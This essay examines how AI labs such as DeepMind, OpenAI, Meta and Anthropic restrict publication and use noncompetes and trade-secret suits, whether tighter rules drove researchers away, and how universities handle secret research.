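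Google DeepMind has its headquarters in the United Kingdom, where non-competes are legal if they are "reasonable". TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind prevented some staff, especially those working on its Gemini models, from joining rivals for months after they quit. Some senior researchers faced a year of garden leave, a paid period after resignation during which an employee may not work for a rival. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

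Garden leave delays a leak much as an embargo on a paper does, but it also delays the spread of tacit knowledge. If a training method gives a lab a 12-month lead, a year's leave keeps a departing researcher from explaining the method elsewhere until the lead is over, and six months' leave covers half of it. The lab has to pay people who are doing no work, but a year's leave for 20 researchers earning $1 million each would cost $20 million, a small sum for a large lab trying to protect an important method.

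A noncompete can also make it harder for a researcher to find a new job. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former DeepMind employee asked. If DeepMind's publication rules have also kept a researcher from releasing recent work, she would return to the job market with an even longer gap in her public record. Researchers who foresee this may ask for more money before they join, or go elsewhere. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, said that DeepMind staff were contacting him every week to ask how to escape their contracts, though he had become a manager at Microsoft, a rival, and had an interest in saying so.

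TechRepublic also reports that some researchers based in Britain were considering moving to California to avoid the restrictions. If they did, DeepMind's own restrictions would have led them to move somewhere it had less power to stop them joining a competitor.

### The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

Lawyers told Law360 that AI companies have been turning to trade-secret lawsuits as they compete for engineers (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*). According to Mondaq, plaintiffs filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases of all kinds in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024 and the most since the Defend Trade Secrets Act took effect in 2016.

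| Case | What the plaintiff alleged | Position by mid-October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Former xAI staff took source code and training methods to OpenAI | Dismissed in February, and again in June without permission to amend |
| Apple v. OpenAI | OpenAI obtained hardware secrets from Apple staff it hired or interviewed | Continuing; OpenAI agreed in October not to use the disputed information |
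| AI software company v. SAP | Three former employees took secrets to SAP | A magistrate judge said in August that the case should proceed |

The xAI case was the closest of these to frontier research. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight xAI engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession. It alleged that two of them had taken source code and other confidential material. OpenAI moved to dismiss, arguing that the complaint didn't allege that OpenAI itself had acquired, used or known about any trade secrets.

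Judge Rita Lin agreed. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) quotes her as saying, "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". xAI hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI persuaded anyone to steal xAI's secrets, or that the former employees used them after they arrived. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so Lin did not decide whether the secrets had stayed safe.

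xAI then narrowed its case to one engineer, Xuechen Li, who it said had disclosed its methods for training Grok 4, its flagship model at the time, in a presentation to OpenAI recruiters. OpenAI said that Li never worked for it and that it obtained no xAI secrets. In June 2026, Lin dismissed this version as well. She found too little reason to infer that OpenAI's engineers knew they were seeing trade secrets, and held that merely receiving secrets from a candidate isn't enough to make a company liable. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* adds that she considered it routine for interviewers to ask about past work. A contrary ruling, she wrote, could expose employers to liability whenever they did so.

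A job interview could leak a lab's methods even if the candidate never changes jobs. A publication ban may make this more likely, because a candidate whose best work is all secret can't show her ability by discussing recent papers. She has to describe her work vaguely or risk saying too much. She may be personally liable if she breaks her confidentiality agreement, and xAI sued a former engineer separately from its suit against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit may discourage candidates from talking, but if one does talk, the rival will still know what she said.

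Suing without enough evidence can also be expensive. In July, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay just over $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, arguing that xAI had brought the claim in bad faith.

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed the same month, concerns consumer devices rather than AI models, but Apple cited more evidence. It alleged that a former engineer kept a company laptop and used a bug to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI, and that OpenAI's hardware chief told candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. In August, Apple said at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI denied wrongdoing and accused Apple of trying to stop employees from leaving.

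At a hearing on 14 October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continued, and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against a former employee who had returned to Apple. Neither company had proved its claims.

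A judge also said the trade secret case against SAP, a German software company, should go ahead at an early stage, according to *SAP Should Face AI Co.'s Trade Secret Case, Judge Says* (Lidgett, 2026). Because the case was in Texas, it doesn't show how a Californian judge would treat a similar claim.

Apple could describe downloads and physical parts, which leave traces, but a researcher who remembers a training method leaves none. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that proof of use will be one of the hardest questions in such cases, and the court in xAI's case never reached it. A finished model doesn't normally show how its developers trained it, and a rival can say that it found the method itself. To disprove that, a lab would probably need the rival's code, messages and experiment records, but it has to make a plausible case before a court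 will order the rival to hand them over.

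## What happened when AI labs changed their publication rules?

If researchers care enough about publishing to act on it, a lab that tightens its rules should lose people and find hiring harder, and a lab that loosens them should find hiring easier. Apple loosened its rules in 2016. OpenAI, Google and Meta later tightened theirs. Each company also changed its pay, products or managers at around the same time, so the effects of the new rules are hard to isolate. But people inside and outside the labs said what they thought of the rules, and some employees left.

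### Apple allows papers

Until December 2016, Apple banned its AI researchers from publishing, to keep secret anything that might end up in a product, according to Reisinger (2016) in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*. A year earlier, Apple hadn't produced any AI papers, while researchers at Google and other rivals published regularly. AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says* adds that Apple told its AI staff to lock their offices when they went out and didn't tell them about similar teams inside the company.

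The claim that secrecy hurt Apple's hiring comes largely from professors whom Bloomberg interviewed in 2015. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "the really strong people don't want to go into a closed environment", according to *Apple’s Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (2015). He said they ask whom they will work with, how much freedom they will have and whether they will remain part of the scientific community. Trevor Darrell, who managed a machine-learning centre at Berkeley, thought Apple also risked putting off promising graduate students. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015) reports that Richard Zemel of the University of Toronto called the company "completely out of the loop".

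Professors who train these students probably hear which employers the students avoid. But academics tend to value publishing more than most people do, and none of the three gave numbers. Apple was still hiring dozens of AI specialists at the time.

In February 2016, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman emailed Elon Musk, who was helping to fund OpenAI, that Apple was "a bit desperate" and offering people $550,000 in cash, presumably with stock on top. He didn't think anyone good was accepting. He put one leading Google researcher's pay at $765,000, of which $165,000 was cash and $600,000 was stock. Apple's offer was therefore higher only if it included more than $215,000 a year in stock, and Brockman didn't know whether it did. He was trying to hire the same people, so his opinion of those who accepted Apple's offers isn't impartial.

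Apple announced in December 2016 that its scientists could publish AI research, and its first paper came out the same month. The paper described a way to improve image recognition by training on computer-generated pictures. The researchers had submitted it on 15 November, so Apple must have decided to allow at least this paper before announcing the change. Reisinger presents the new rule as a response to criticism from scientists and to Apple's trouble attracting top talent.

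Apple allowed only selective publishing and didn't explain how it would choose which results to release. Reisinger points out that it still had competitors to worry about. The change suggests that Apple's managers thought the ban was keeping good people away, and they knew more than the professors did about who had turned them down. But it doesn't show that the ban itself put candidates off, because Apple also stopped researchers from talking to other teams, which they may have minded more. A lab could forbid papers and still let its own staff talk freely to one another. *Apple's artificial intelligence work* cites Apple Maps as an example of what can go wrong when AI teams are cut off from colleagues as well as outsiders.

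### OpenAI plans to become less open

OpenAI's founders discussed limits on openness before they launched the lab. In a November 2015 email, Sam Altman proposed that OpenAI should need its board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' contracts should mention this. OpenAI (2024) published the email in December 2024 during its legal dispute with Elon Musk.

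In January 2016, someone argued in a message to Musk that giving away AI research could be dangerous, and linked to an essay about what might happen if AI improved very quickly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. Sutskever replied that, in that case, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, but he thought that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup".

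OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in a March 2024 post to show that Musk had never expected the company to give away its most advanced work, but the post's main text ended the quotation just before Sutskever's remark about recruitment. That remark is unusually direct evidence for the argument that firms publish in order to hire, because Sutskever, a founder, was writing privately to his colleagues and had no reason to impress candidates.

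Recruitment was an urgent problem for OpenAI. In December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole founding team, and the day after the launch, OpenAI raised their salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Even so, the founders admitted in their draft announcement that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. By February 2016, a Facebook engineer earning $800,000 a year, much of it in stock, was close to accepting an OpenAI offer worth about $300,000, including the target bonus.

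The researcher who gave up more than 60% of his pay to join OpenAI must have wanted something besides the freedom to publish, because Facebook let its AI researchers publish too. Perhaps he was drawn by OpenAI's mission, its staff or the chance to join early. For OpenAI, openness was more a requirement for hiring such researchers than an advantage over Facebook or Google. If OpenAI had been secretive, it would have had to ask them to give up publishing as well as most of their pay.

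OpenAI's need for money soon grew. In February 2016, Sutskever wrote that powerful ideas came from top people and that large computing clusters mattered less. By June 2017, he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. Investors who provide that much money usually want a product that competitors can't copy from a paper, so the need for funding probably made secrecy more attractive. Musk gave another reason for caution in July, when he forwarded an article about China's AI plans and warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed.

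But OpenAI still needed people. In the same month, Sutskever described the number of smart people trying out ideas as a bottleneck and proposed growing the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

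OpenAI continued to publish detailed papers for some time, including the one on GPT-3 in 2020. The clearest break came in March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons, and Sutskever called the company's earlier openness a mistake. Fox Business mentions that AI companies may also have a legal motive for secrecy, because describing their training data could invite lawsuits if it included copyrighted material.

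OpenAI kept growing after this. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97% a year. Sutskever's plan appears to have worked: OpenAI used openness to attract its early staff and gave it up once it could offer other things, such as ChatGPT, computing power and valuable shares.

Timing may also have helped OpenAI keep its researchers. Google had restricted its own papers only a month before the GPT-4 report, so researchers who disliked OpenAI's new secrecy could no longer count on more freedom to publish at Google. This fits the outside-option argument, although shares worth $1.5 million a year might have kept most people at OpenAI whatever Google did.

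### Google DeepMind tightens its review

Jeff Dean ran Google's AI department like a university, and it published nearly 500 studies between 2019 and early 2023. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he told staff to hold off sharing their work, according to Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Google wanted products to come before papers. That April, it merged Google Brain, the best-known part of Dean's department, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014.

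The Financial Times interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists and reported in April 2025 that the company had further tightened its publication rules. DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting, required several approvals and embargoed some papers about generative AI for up to six months. It reportedly refused to release others. These included papers with sensitive details of the Gemini models and comparisons in which Gemini did badly, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. DeepMind also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as one of those companies.

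DeepMind acknowledged that the policy had changed. It replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

A six-month delay is long enough for a researcher to miss a major conference, and most of those are held once a year. A paper that compares Gemini unfavourably with a rival won't be published however long the researcher waits.

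In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose start-up builds AI for scientists, doubts that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold as readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and has been very useful to biologists. But the reported embargo was for strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, so it may not have covered work like AlphaFold.

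Some staff were unhappy with the restrictions. One told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer for a researcher". The remark fits the idea that another paper is worth most to someone early in their career, but the speaker was anonymous, so their seniority is unknown. According to ITdaily, some people left directly because of the restrictions. Neither outlet reported how many staff were unhappy or left.

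Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI systems misbehave, joined Google Brain in 2018. In March 2025, a month before the Financial Times report, he announced that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. He explained in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he believed research on security flaws should be open by default and that papers shouldn't read like press releases or legal briefs. DeepMind's leaders didn't share these beliefs, he wrote, and getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years.

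He had still continued to publish. He admitted that outsiders might think nothing was wrong, but said he had published only by pushing ahead regardless of the rules. Counting his papers would therefore not have revealed the problem until he left, and would also have left out papers that less stubborn colleagues gave up on.

Carlini had a strong reputation and several other options. He had potential funders for a security non-profit, and he briefly considered a university post, which would have given him the most freedom to publish. He chose Anthropic mainly because he wanted to influence the design of frontier models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and he could leave a company after two months without letting anyone down. Although he left DeepMind because of its publication rules, he didn't choose the employer with the loosest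 ones. He doesn't mention what Anthropic paid him.

Other staff objected to the broader change of direction. A former DeepMind research scientist told Sifted that he left partly because he didn't know whether his fundamental research would survive the pressure for commercial results. He might have left even if DeepMind had let him publish everything. Google's rivalry with OpenAI led it both to restrict papers and to move people and computing power to Gemini. The effects of these two changes are difficult to separate because a biologist moved from protein research to Gemini, for example, loses her project and her papers at the same time.

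### Meta adds a review, and LeCun leaves

Meta was the last large American AI company to keep an academic-style laboratory. FAIR, its fundamental AI research group, where Yann LeCun had worked since 2013, published papers and shared its work widely. In October 2025, The Information reported that FAIR's papers now had to go through an additional review before release. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, the report drew on six people familiar with the matter, and some employees thought the review limited their scientific freedom. Meta reportedly denied that it had stopped anyone from publishing.

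Both accounts could be true, because an extra reviewer can delay a paper, ask for cuts or discourage someone from starting it without the company forbidding anything. The public reports give less detail about Meta's rule than about DeepMind's, so it isn't clear how many papers the review affected.

LeCun considered stepping down in September, partly because Meta had named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its new superintelligence labs. On 19 November, he told colleagues in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). He had several reasons to leave besides the review, so it would be wrong to attribute his departure mainly to it.

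Yann LeCun thought that large language models, on which Meta was spending heavily, were the wrong approach to human-level AI. He wanted to build systems that simulate cause and effect, which he had said might take about a decade to mature. According to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's exit highlights tensions in Meta's shifting AI strategy* (2025), he had reported to Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, but after a reorganisation he reported to Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had hired to lead its AI effort. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. Sherwood News adds that the company had been pressuring FAIR over the direction of its research.

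Some of this predated the new review. Fortune (2025) reported that Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research division, FAIR, was already stepping down in April 2025. Former employees had told the magazine earlier that year that FAIR was "dying a slow death" because Meta favoured its commercial teams.

LeCun's next steps suggest that he cared about both publishing and his choice of research. His new company, AMI Labs, has promised to publish its findings. But Meta planned to partner with the start-up, which would be surprising if he had left angry about his papers. LeCun, who had won computing's highest award, was also well known enough to raise money for his own company and set its rules, while most of his colleagues at FAIR were not.

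Meta had lost researchers before this despite its open publication policy. In 2023, it published a paper describing Llama, its large language model, and more than half of the paper's authors left within months, according to Fortune (2025). The paper may have helped rivals find them, but they may also have left for higher pay or to start companies.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let staff publish

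Anthropic has become the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind, but it withholds some of its research. In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, it said it generally didn't publish research that makes AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It does publish a lot of safety research.

After more than twenty hours of conversations with people at Anthropic, from its founders to junior researchers, Carlini concluded that they shared his approach to publishing security research. By his account, the company keeps its work on training better models and designing products private because it doesn't consider that work research. It publishes safety work, which it does consider research, because it doesn't think safety should be a competitive advantage. He adds that some people who work on security there apply published methods to the products instead of writing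 papers.

Anthropic was therefore probably a more open employer for Carlini than DeepMind, which had reportedly blocked some papers about weaknesses in AI systems. It may have been at least as restrictive as DeepMind for someone who wanted to publish a new training method. The people who left DeepMind in order to publish were probably mostly working on safety, security and other subjects on which Anthropic releases research. Engineers who moved from training Gemini to training Claude almost certainly did so for other reasons.

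Carlini also admits that he received special treatment and doesn't know whether Anthropic would give others the same assurances. A company's general policy may therefore matter less to a star researcher than what he can negotiate. This would make it easier for a lab to keep most of its work secret, since it can offer exceptions to the few people who would otherwise refuse to join. Those exceptions could also cause resentment among colleagues who didn't get them.

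The GPT-4 report, which gave test results but withheld the training method, is a good guide to OpenAI's policy on its main models. OpenAI's 2018 charter left more room for publishing research on safety, policy and standards. OpenAI's rules therefore broadly resemble Anthropic's, although the two companies may decide differently about a particular paper. Researchers who left DeepMind have mostly been choosing between different selective publishing policies.

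### Did stricter rules drive people away from DeepMind?

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers, has the most detailed public figures on these moves. In August 2026, it used public information to follow 20,900 research scientists, machine-learning engineers and similar staff at ten companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical employees. Nolan cautions that the data may undercount research and advanced-engineering staff.

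In these data, DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said DeepMind's decline coincided with its tighter publication rules, and the company's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of its main attractions.

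The first problem with this inference is that the ratio depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 people and lose 100, so staff are equally likely to leave either one. If one lab grows by 10%, it hires 200 people and has a ratio of 2. If the other doubles in size, it hires 1,100 and has a ratio of 11.

If a company's headcount grows by a share g in a year and it hires R people for each one who leaves, the share of its starting staff who leave is

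g/(R − 1)

This formula and Zeki's growth rates give an estimate of how often people leave. Anthropic grew by about 152% a year, which with a ratio of 22 implies that about 7% of its staff left each year. OpenAI grew by 97%, which with a ratio of 5.7 implies about 21%. These estimates are approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025. On these figures, people leave OpenAI about three times as often as Anthropic, so faster growth doesn't fully explain Anthropic's high ratio.

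The same calculation is almost useless for DeepMind. Its headcount grew by about 27% a year on average. At that rate, the 2023 ratio would imply that 2% of staff left each year, and the 2026 ratio would imply 27%. But growth in those quarters could have been very different from the average. A fall in the ratio from 12 to 2 could mean that six times as many people were leaving, that DeepMind was hiring a sixth as many, or some combination of the two. Stricter publication rules or a smaller hiring budget could cause either change.

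DeepMind's hiring probably weakened, at least in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Its share of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted there fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki says that hiring across the sector grew by 23% a year. If hiring in the region grew at that rate for three years, DeepMind's own hiring there fell by only about 30%, and the rest of its lost share was due to other companies hiring more.

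The dates also fit Hurd's explanation poorly. The ratio of 12 comes from the spring of 2023, after Dean had told Google's AI staff to hold back their papers. If that restriction lowered the ratio, it either did so later or had already brought it down to 12 from a higher level. Google also merged Brain and DeepMind that quarter. When Brain's researchers changed their employer to Google DeepMind on their online profiles, they may have looked like new hires, which would have inflated the starting figure unless Zeki corrected for it.

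The final figure is uncertain because Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, before the third quarter ended. Dean and several other prominent researchers left that month, which could have made the unfinished quarter look unusually bad. Some people also take months to update their profiles after changing jobs.

The published figures leave out the quarters between spring 2023 and summer 2026, so they can't show how much of the fall happened before April 2025. If the ratio had already dropped to 3 by then, the tougher review can't have caused most of the decline. If it was still at 10, the review would be a more plausible cause, though far from certain. But Carlini said that approval had been getting harder for several years, so the news coverage may have made a gradual change look like a sudden one in April 2025.

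Other measures of the same companies can also give very different results. Zeki's ratio of 3 for Meta includes research engineers and other technical staff, while People in AI counted research scientists and found that Meta lost slightly more than it hired over a year. Layoffs could distort either figure, because some of the 600 people whose jobs Meta cut would appear as departures even if they had been happy there.

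### Who left, and where they went

In the year to August 2026, 25% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. All three labs publish selectively, and Meta had introduced its own extra review, so these moves would be surprising if people were leaving in order to publish. The other 40% went elsewhere, and Zeki's published figures don't show how many of them joined universities or more open companies.

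Some of the most prominent people who left founded start-ups. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which investors have since valued at $5.1 billion. Dean and three colleagues left to start Discovery Loop. Founders can choose their research and set their own publication policy, but they also own a large part of the company, so it is not clear from their moves which of these they wanted most.

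The specialities of the researchers who left are a better test, because DeepMind reportedly aimed its embargo at generative AI. Nolan reports that specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in a year and 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind became stronger in robotics and in machine learning for science, where its papers were presumably less sensitive.

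DeepMind may have gained language-model specialists overall, although Zeki describes the difference as a net loss. The specialists made up a smaller share of hires than of leavers, but if DeepMind hired two people for every one it lost, it gained 31 specialists for every 19 who left. The figures also don't include the specialists' share of DeepMind's existing staff. If that share is about 19%, they were no more likely to leave than anyone else.

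If language-model specialists did leave more often, the embargo, outside recruitment or both could be responsible, because these are the researchers Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta most want to hire. A better comparison would be between DeepMind language-model researchers who used to publish often and equally experienced ones who rarely did. Rivals would try to recruit both groups, but the new rules would restrict the frequent publishers more. If departures rose much more among the frequent publishers after April 2025, the rules probably caused at least part of the difference. Rivals might still find frequent publishers easier to identify, so the comparison should leave out anyone whose papers were attracting offers before the change.

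The AlphaFold group shows how hard it is to attribute departures to a single cause. AlphaFold2 earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a Nobel Prize, and 13 of the paper's 29 named authors have since left DeepMind. They had good reason to value publishing, since the paper had made their names. But the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year, many of them to Gemini. Jumper and two co-authors went to Anthropic, which is not an obvious choice for someone who mainly wants to publish biology.

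DeepMind employees interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) gave many reasons for the departures, including aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at being behind in the AI race and a rush to join companies before they went public. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people were burning out. Google had paid some staff large retention bonuses, without which even more might have left. A Google spokesperson said that people regularly moved between technology companies.

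Ethical concerns were also a reason to leave. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to reconsider a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 and cited the deal as the trigger. His case is as well documented as Carlini's, but it has nothing to do with publishing papers. The two cases show that each motive was strong enough to make one person leave, but not how many others shared it.

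When Nolan asked three current and two former DeepMind staff about the recent departures, they listed cash offers, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, frustration over Google's position, and low morale, but not publication rules. The article's link between stricter rules and departures comes mainly from Zeki, although one former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 were suddenly expected to build products for Google.

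The rules therefore led some people, including Carlini, to leave DeepMind, but they probably account for only a small part of the fall from 12 to 2. Most of the leavers whose destinations are known chose labs that also keep their training methods secret, and the staff who spoke about the recent departures emphasized money and morale more than the rules. The figures don't count anyone who decided not to apply to DeepMind because of its embargo.

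## Can universities and government projects keep such research secret?

Many universities forbid secret research on campus, so they would have to break their own rules to keep an algorithmic insight secret for long. That makes a university the clearest alternative to a secretive AI lab for a researcher who wants to publish. A government project could keep an insight secret for decades, because people who do classified work need official permission to write about it, but such a project can hire far fewer of the people likely to find one.

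### What universities forbid

Stanford's faculty resolved in 1969 that "no program of research that requires secrecy" should take place at the university, and a 2016 version of the rule is still in force. Stanford's *Openness in Research* (1969) counts a project as secret if any part of its funding agreement must stay private, or if an outside sponsor is likely to delay its papers for more than 90 days. A project also counts as secret if it depends so heavily on confidential data that a team member without access couldn't participate fully in the intellectual work.

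That last test could rule out some AI projects that publish everything they find. Suppose a company lets a Stanford professor study an unreleased model and write whatever she likes about it, but tells only her how it trained the model. If the research is about training, her students could run experiments without understanding the results, so the project would probably fail the test.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) states that "restricted research is inappropriate at Carnegie Mellon University except in the semi-autonomous units", which are not part of any academic department. Restricted research means classified work and any other work whose results can't be published for more than six months. Under Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014), the university "will not undertake classified research" or accept terms that make publication subject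 to a sponsor's approval.

Universities normally allow short publication delays. Stanford gives sponsors up to 90 days to review a manuscript or apply for a patent. Its dean of research can approve a longer delay, but only if the contract guarantees that the researcher can eventually publish. Carnegie Mellon allows up to six months to protect intellectual property, the same as DeepMind's reported embargo on some generative AI papers. But a sponsor of ordinary campus research at Carnegie Mellon cannot block a paper permanently, as DeepMind can. If a training method gives its owner a 12-month lead, Stanford's normal delay would keep the method secret for up to a quarter of that time, and Carnegie Mellon's for up to half.

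A professor also has a career reason to avoid secret work. Stanford tells committees deciding on appointments and promotions to ignore any scholarship unless its whole Advisory Board can examine it. Carnegie Mellon also ignores restricted work, but will count it in later decisions once the results are public.

Other universities have less strict rules on secret research. The University of California does not normally accept contracts that limit publication, but the head of a campus may make an exception for national security, and no system-wide rule stops staff from joining classified projects elsewhere. According to the university's Academic Senate, the campuses have in practice refused classified research. The University of New Mexico's *Classified Research Policy* (2026) sets terms for people who do classified research at the university or on its behalf.

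Universities' written rules don't prevent every private agreement to restrict research. A faculty committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) heard that professors sometimes felt pressured into handshake agreements that gave a sponsor early access to results or withheld them from others. The committee's report, *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), warned that such promises undermined the university's principles even when the contract itself was acceptable. At the time, MIT's provost could approve exceptions for restricted research on campus but had approved none since 1975. MIT's *Research Policy and Research Support* still rejects contract terms that would endanger the university's research environment, except in "rare instances".

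The committee was willing to help the government with secret work, but only off campus, because secret work on campus would burden people who had no part in it. Department heads would need security clearances to judge their own staff. Foreign students would be unable to enter some laboratories. The government might classify a doctoral student's half-finished thesis on a related subject, and an ordinary paper might need official review because one of its authors also did secret work.

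### How a publication limit can bring in export controls

American export controls limit who may receive certain technology, even inside the United States. If an American engineer shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the next office, the law generally treats that as an export to the colleague's country. Universities employ and teach many foreigners, so they depend on the fundamental research exclusion, which exempts research that they intend to publish.

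The Reagan administration set the policy on federally funded research in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The administration worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology, including from universities. But a National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by former Cornell president Dale Corson, had concluded that open scientific communication accounted for only a small part of the losses. The directive therefore said that the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government should classify the work. It could not restrict unclassified research unless a statute said otherwise.

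The directive defines fundamental research as basic or applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Each agency must decide whether to classify a project before awarding the grant, and must review its grants periodically. An agency that funds a university project on cheaper training therefore has to guess what the team will find. It could classify the work after a breakthrough, but by then the students would know the method and might have posted it online. The directive does not address research that companies fund themselves.

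The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts results from export controls if the researchers are free to publish them and intend to do so. A sponsor may ask for a short delay to protect a patent, or check that a paper doesn't reveal confidential information it supplied. The exemption no longer applies if the sponsor can block a paper because the finding would help a rival, but it returns once that restriction ends. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warns its scientists that a project also loses the exemption if it accepts limits on the nationality of its team.

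A university that loses the exclusion can still do the research. Whether it needs an export licence depends on the technology and on the country of the person receiving it, and many AI methods may not need one. But someone has to check before a foreign student joins the project, and the result could keep the student out. The exclusion covers only the results of the research, so if a company gives a professor its secret training code, the code remains subject to whatever controls applied before.

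Companies can lose the exclusion too, because the regulation applies to any "researcher, institution or company" that decides to withhold a result. An AI lab with many foreign staff therefore has another reason to let them publish.

### Secret laboratories beside open campuses

Universities can still run secret research in separate laboratories. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar during the Second World War, was misnamed to hide its purpose. It started with space for 50 people and grew to nearly 4,000, all of whom worked in secret after the FBI checked their backgrounds. After the war, its scientists described what they had learned in a series of 28 books. They had kept their methods secret for only a few years, and then received public credit for much of the work.

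MIT now does its secret research at Lincoln Laboratory, away from its main campus. The laboratory holds a Top Secret clearance from the Defense Department, according to its *Initial New Hire Onboarding Security Guidance* (2019). MIT's *Working with Lincoln Laboratory* warns professors that only American citizens and other authorised residents may take part in the laboratory's research, which can exclude their students and postdocs, and that working there can make a project lose the fundamental research exclusion.

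The separation between Lincoln and the campus is incomplete. Chan and colleagues found that Lincoln's contract required government approval before the release of any information, classified or not. A professor who collaborated with Lincoln staff might have to submit her own papers to the Defense Department for review, even if Lincoln paid for none of her work. The committee wanted a fund for joint research without that condition, so that Lincoln's restrictions would not extend to professors' work on campus.

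Carnegie Mellon has a similar arrangement at its Software Engineering Institute, whose work includes AI and cybersecurity. The university's *Renewed Mission* announced in 2025 that the Defense Department had extended the institute's contract for five years. Professors may do restricted research there only as consultants or while on formal leave from their departments. This lets a professor who likes publishing spend a year on secret research without giving up her job, although that year's work will be missing from her public record.

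### A professor with two employers

Companies can also hire professors part-time. In 2018, Facebook was promoting "dual affiliation", in which a professor divides her time between a company and a university. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) reported that Facebook had hired at least a dozen AI researchers this way, and that Yann LeCun spent 80% of his time at the company while remaining a professor at New York University. Facebook also opened laboratories near universities for professors who didn't want to move. Jessica Hodgins ran the one in Pittsburgh while working part-time at Carnegie Mellon, according to Fortune (2018).

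Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his co-authors attacked the idea in the essay "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, proposed that professors split their time evenly instead. A professor who gives a company 80% of a five-day week has one day left for her students, teaching and university research, while an even split leaves her two and a half. GeekWire reported that LeCun replied to fears of a brain drain by saying that Facebook saw universities as partners.

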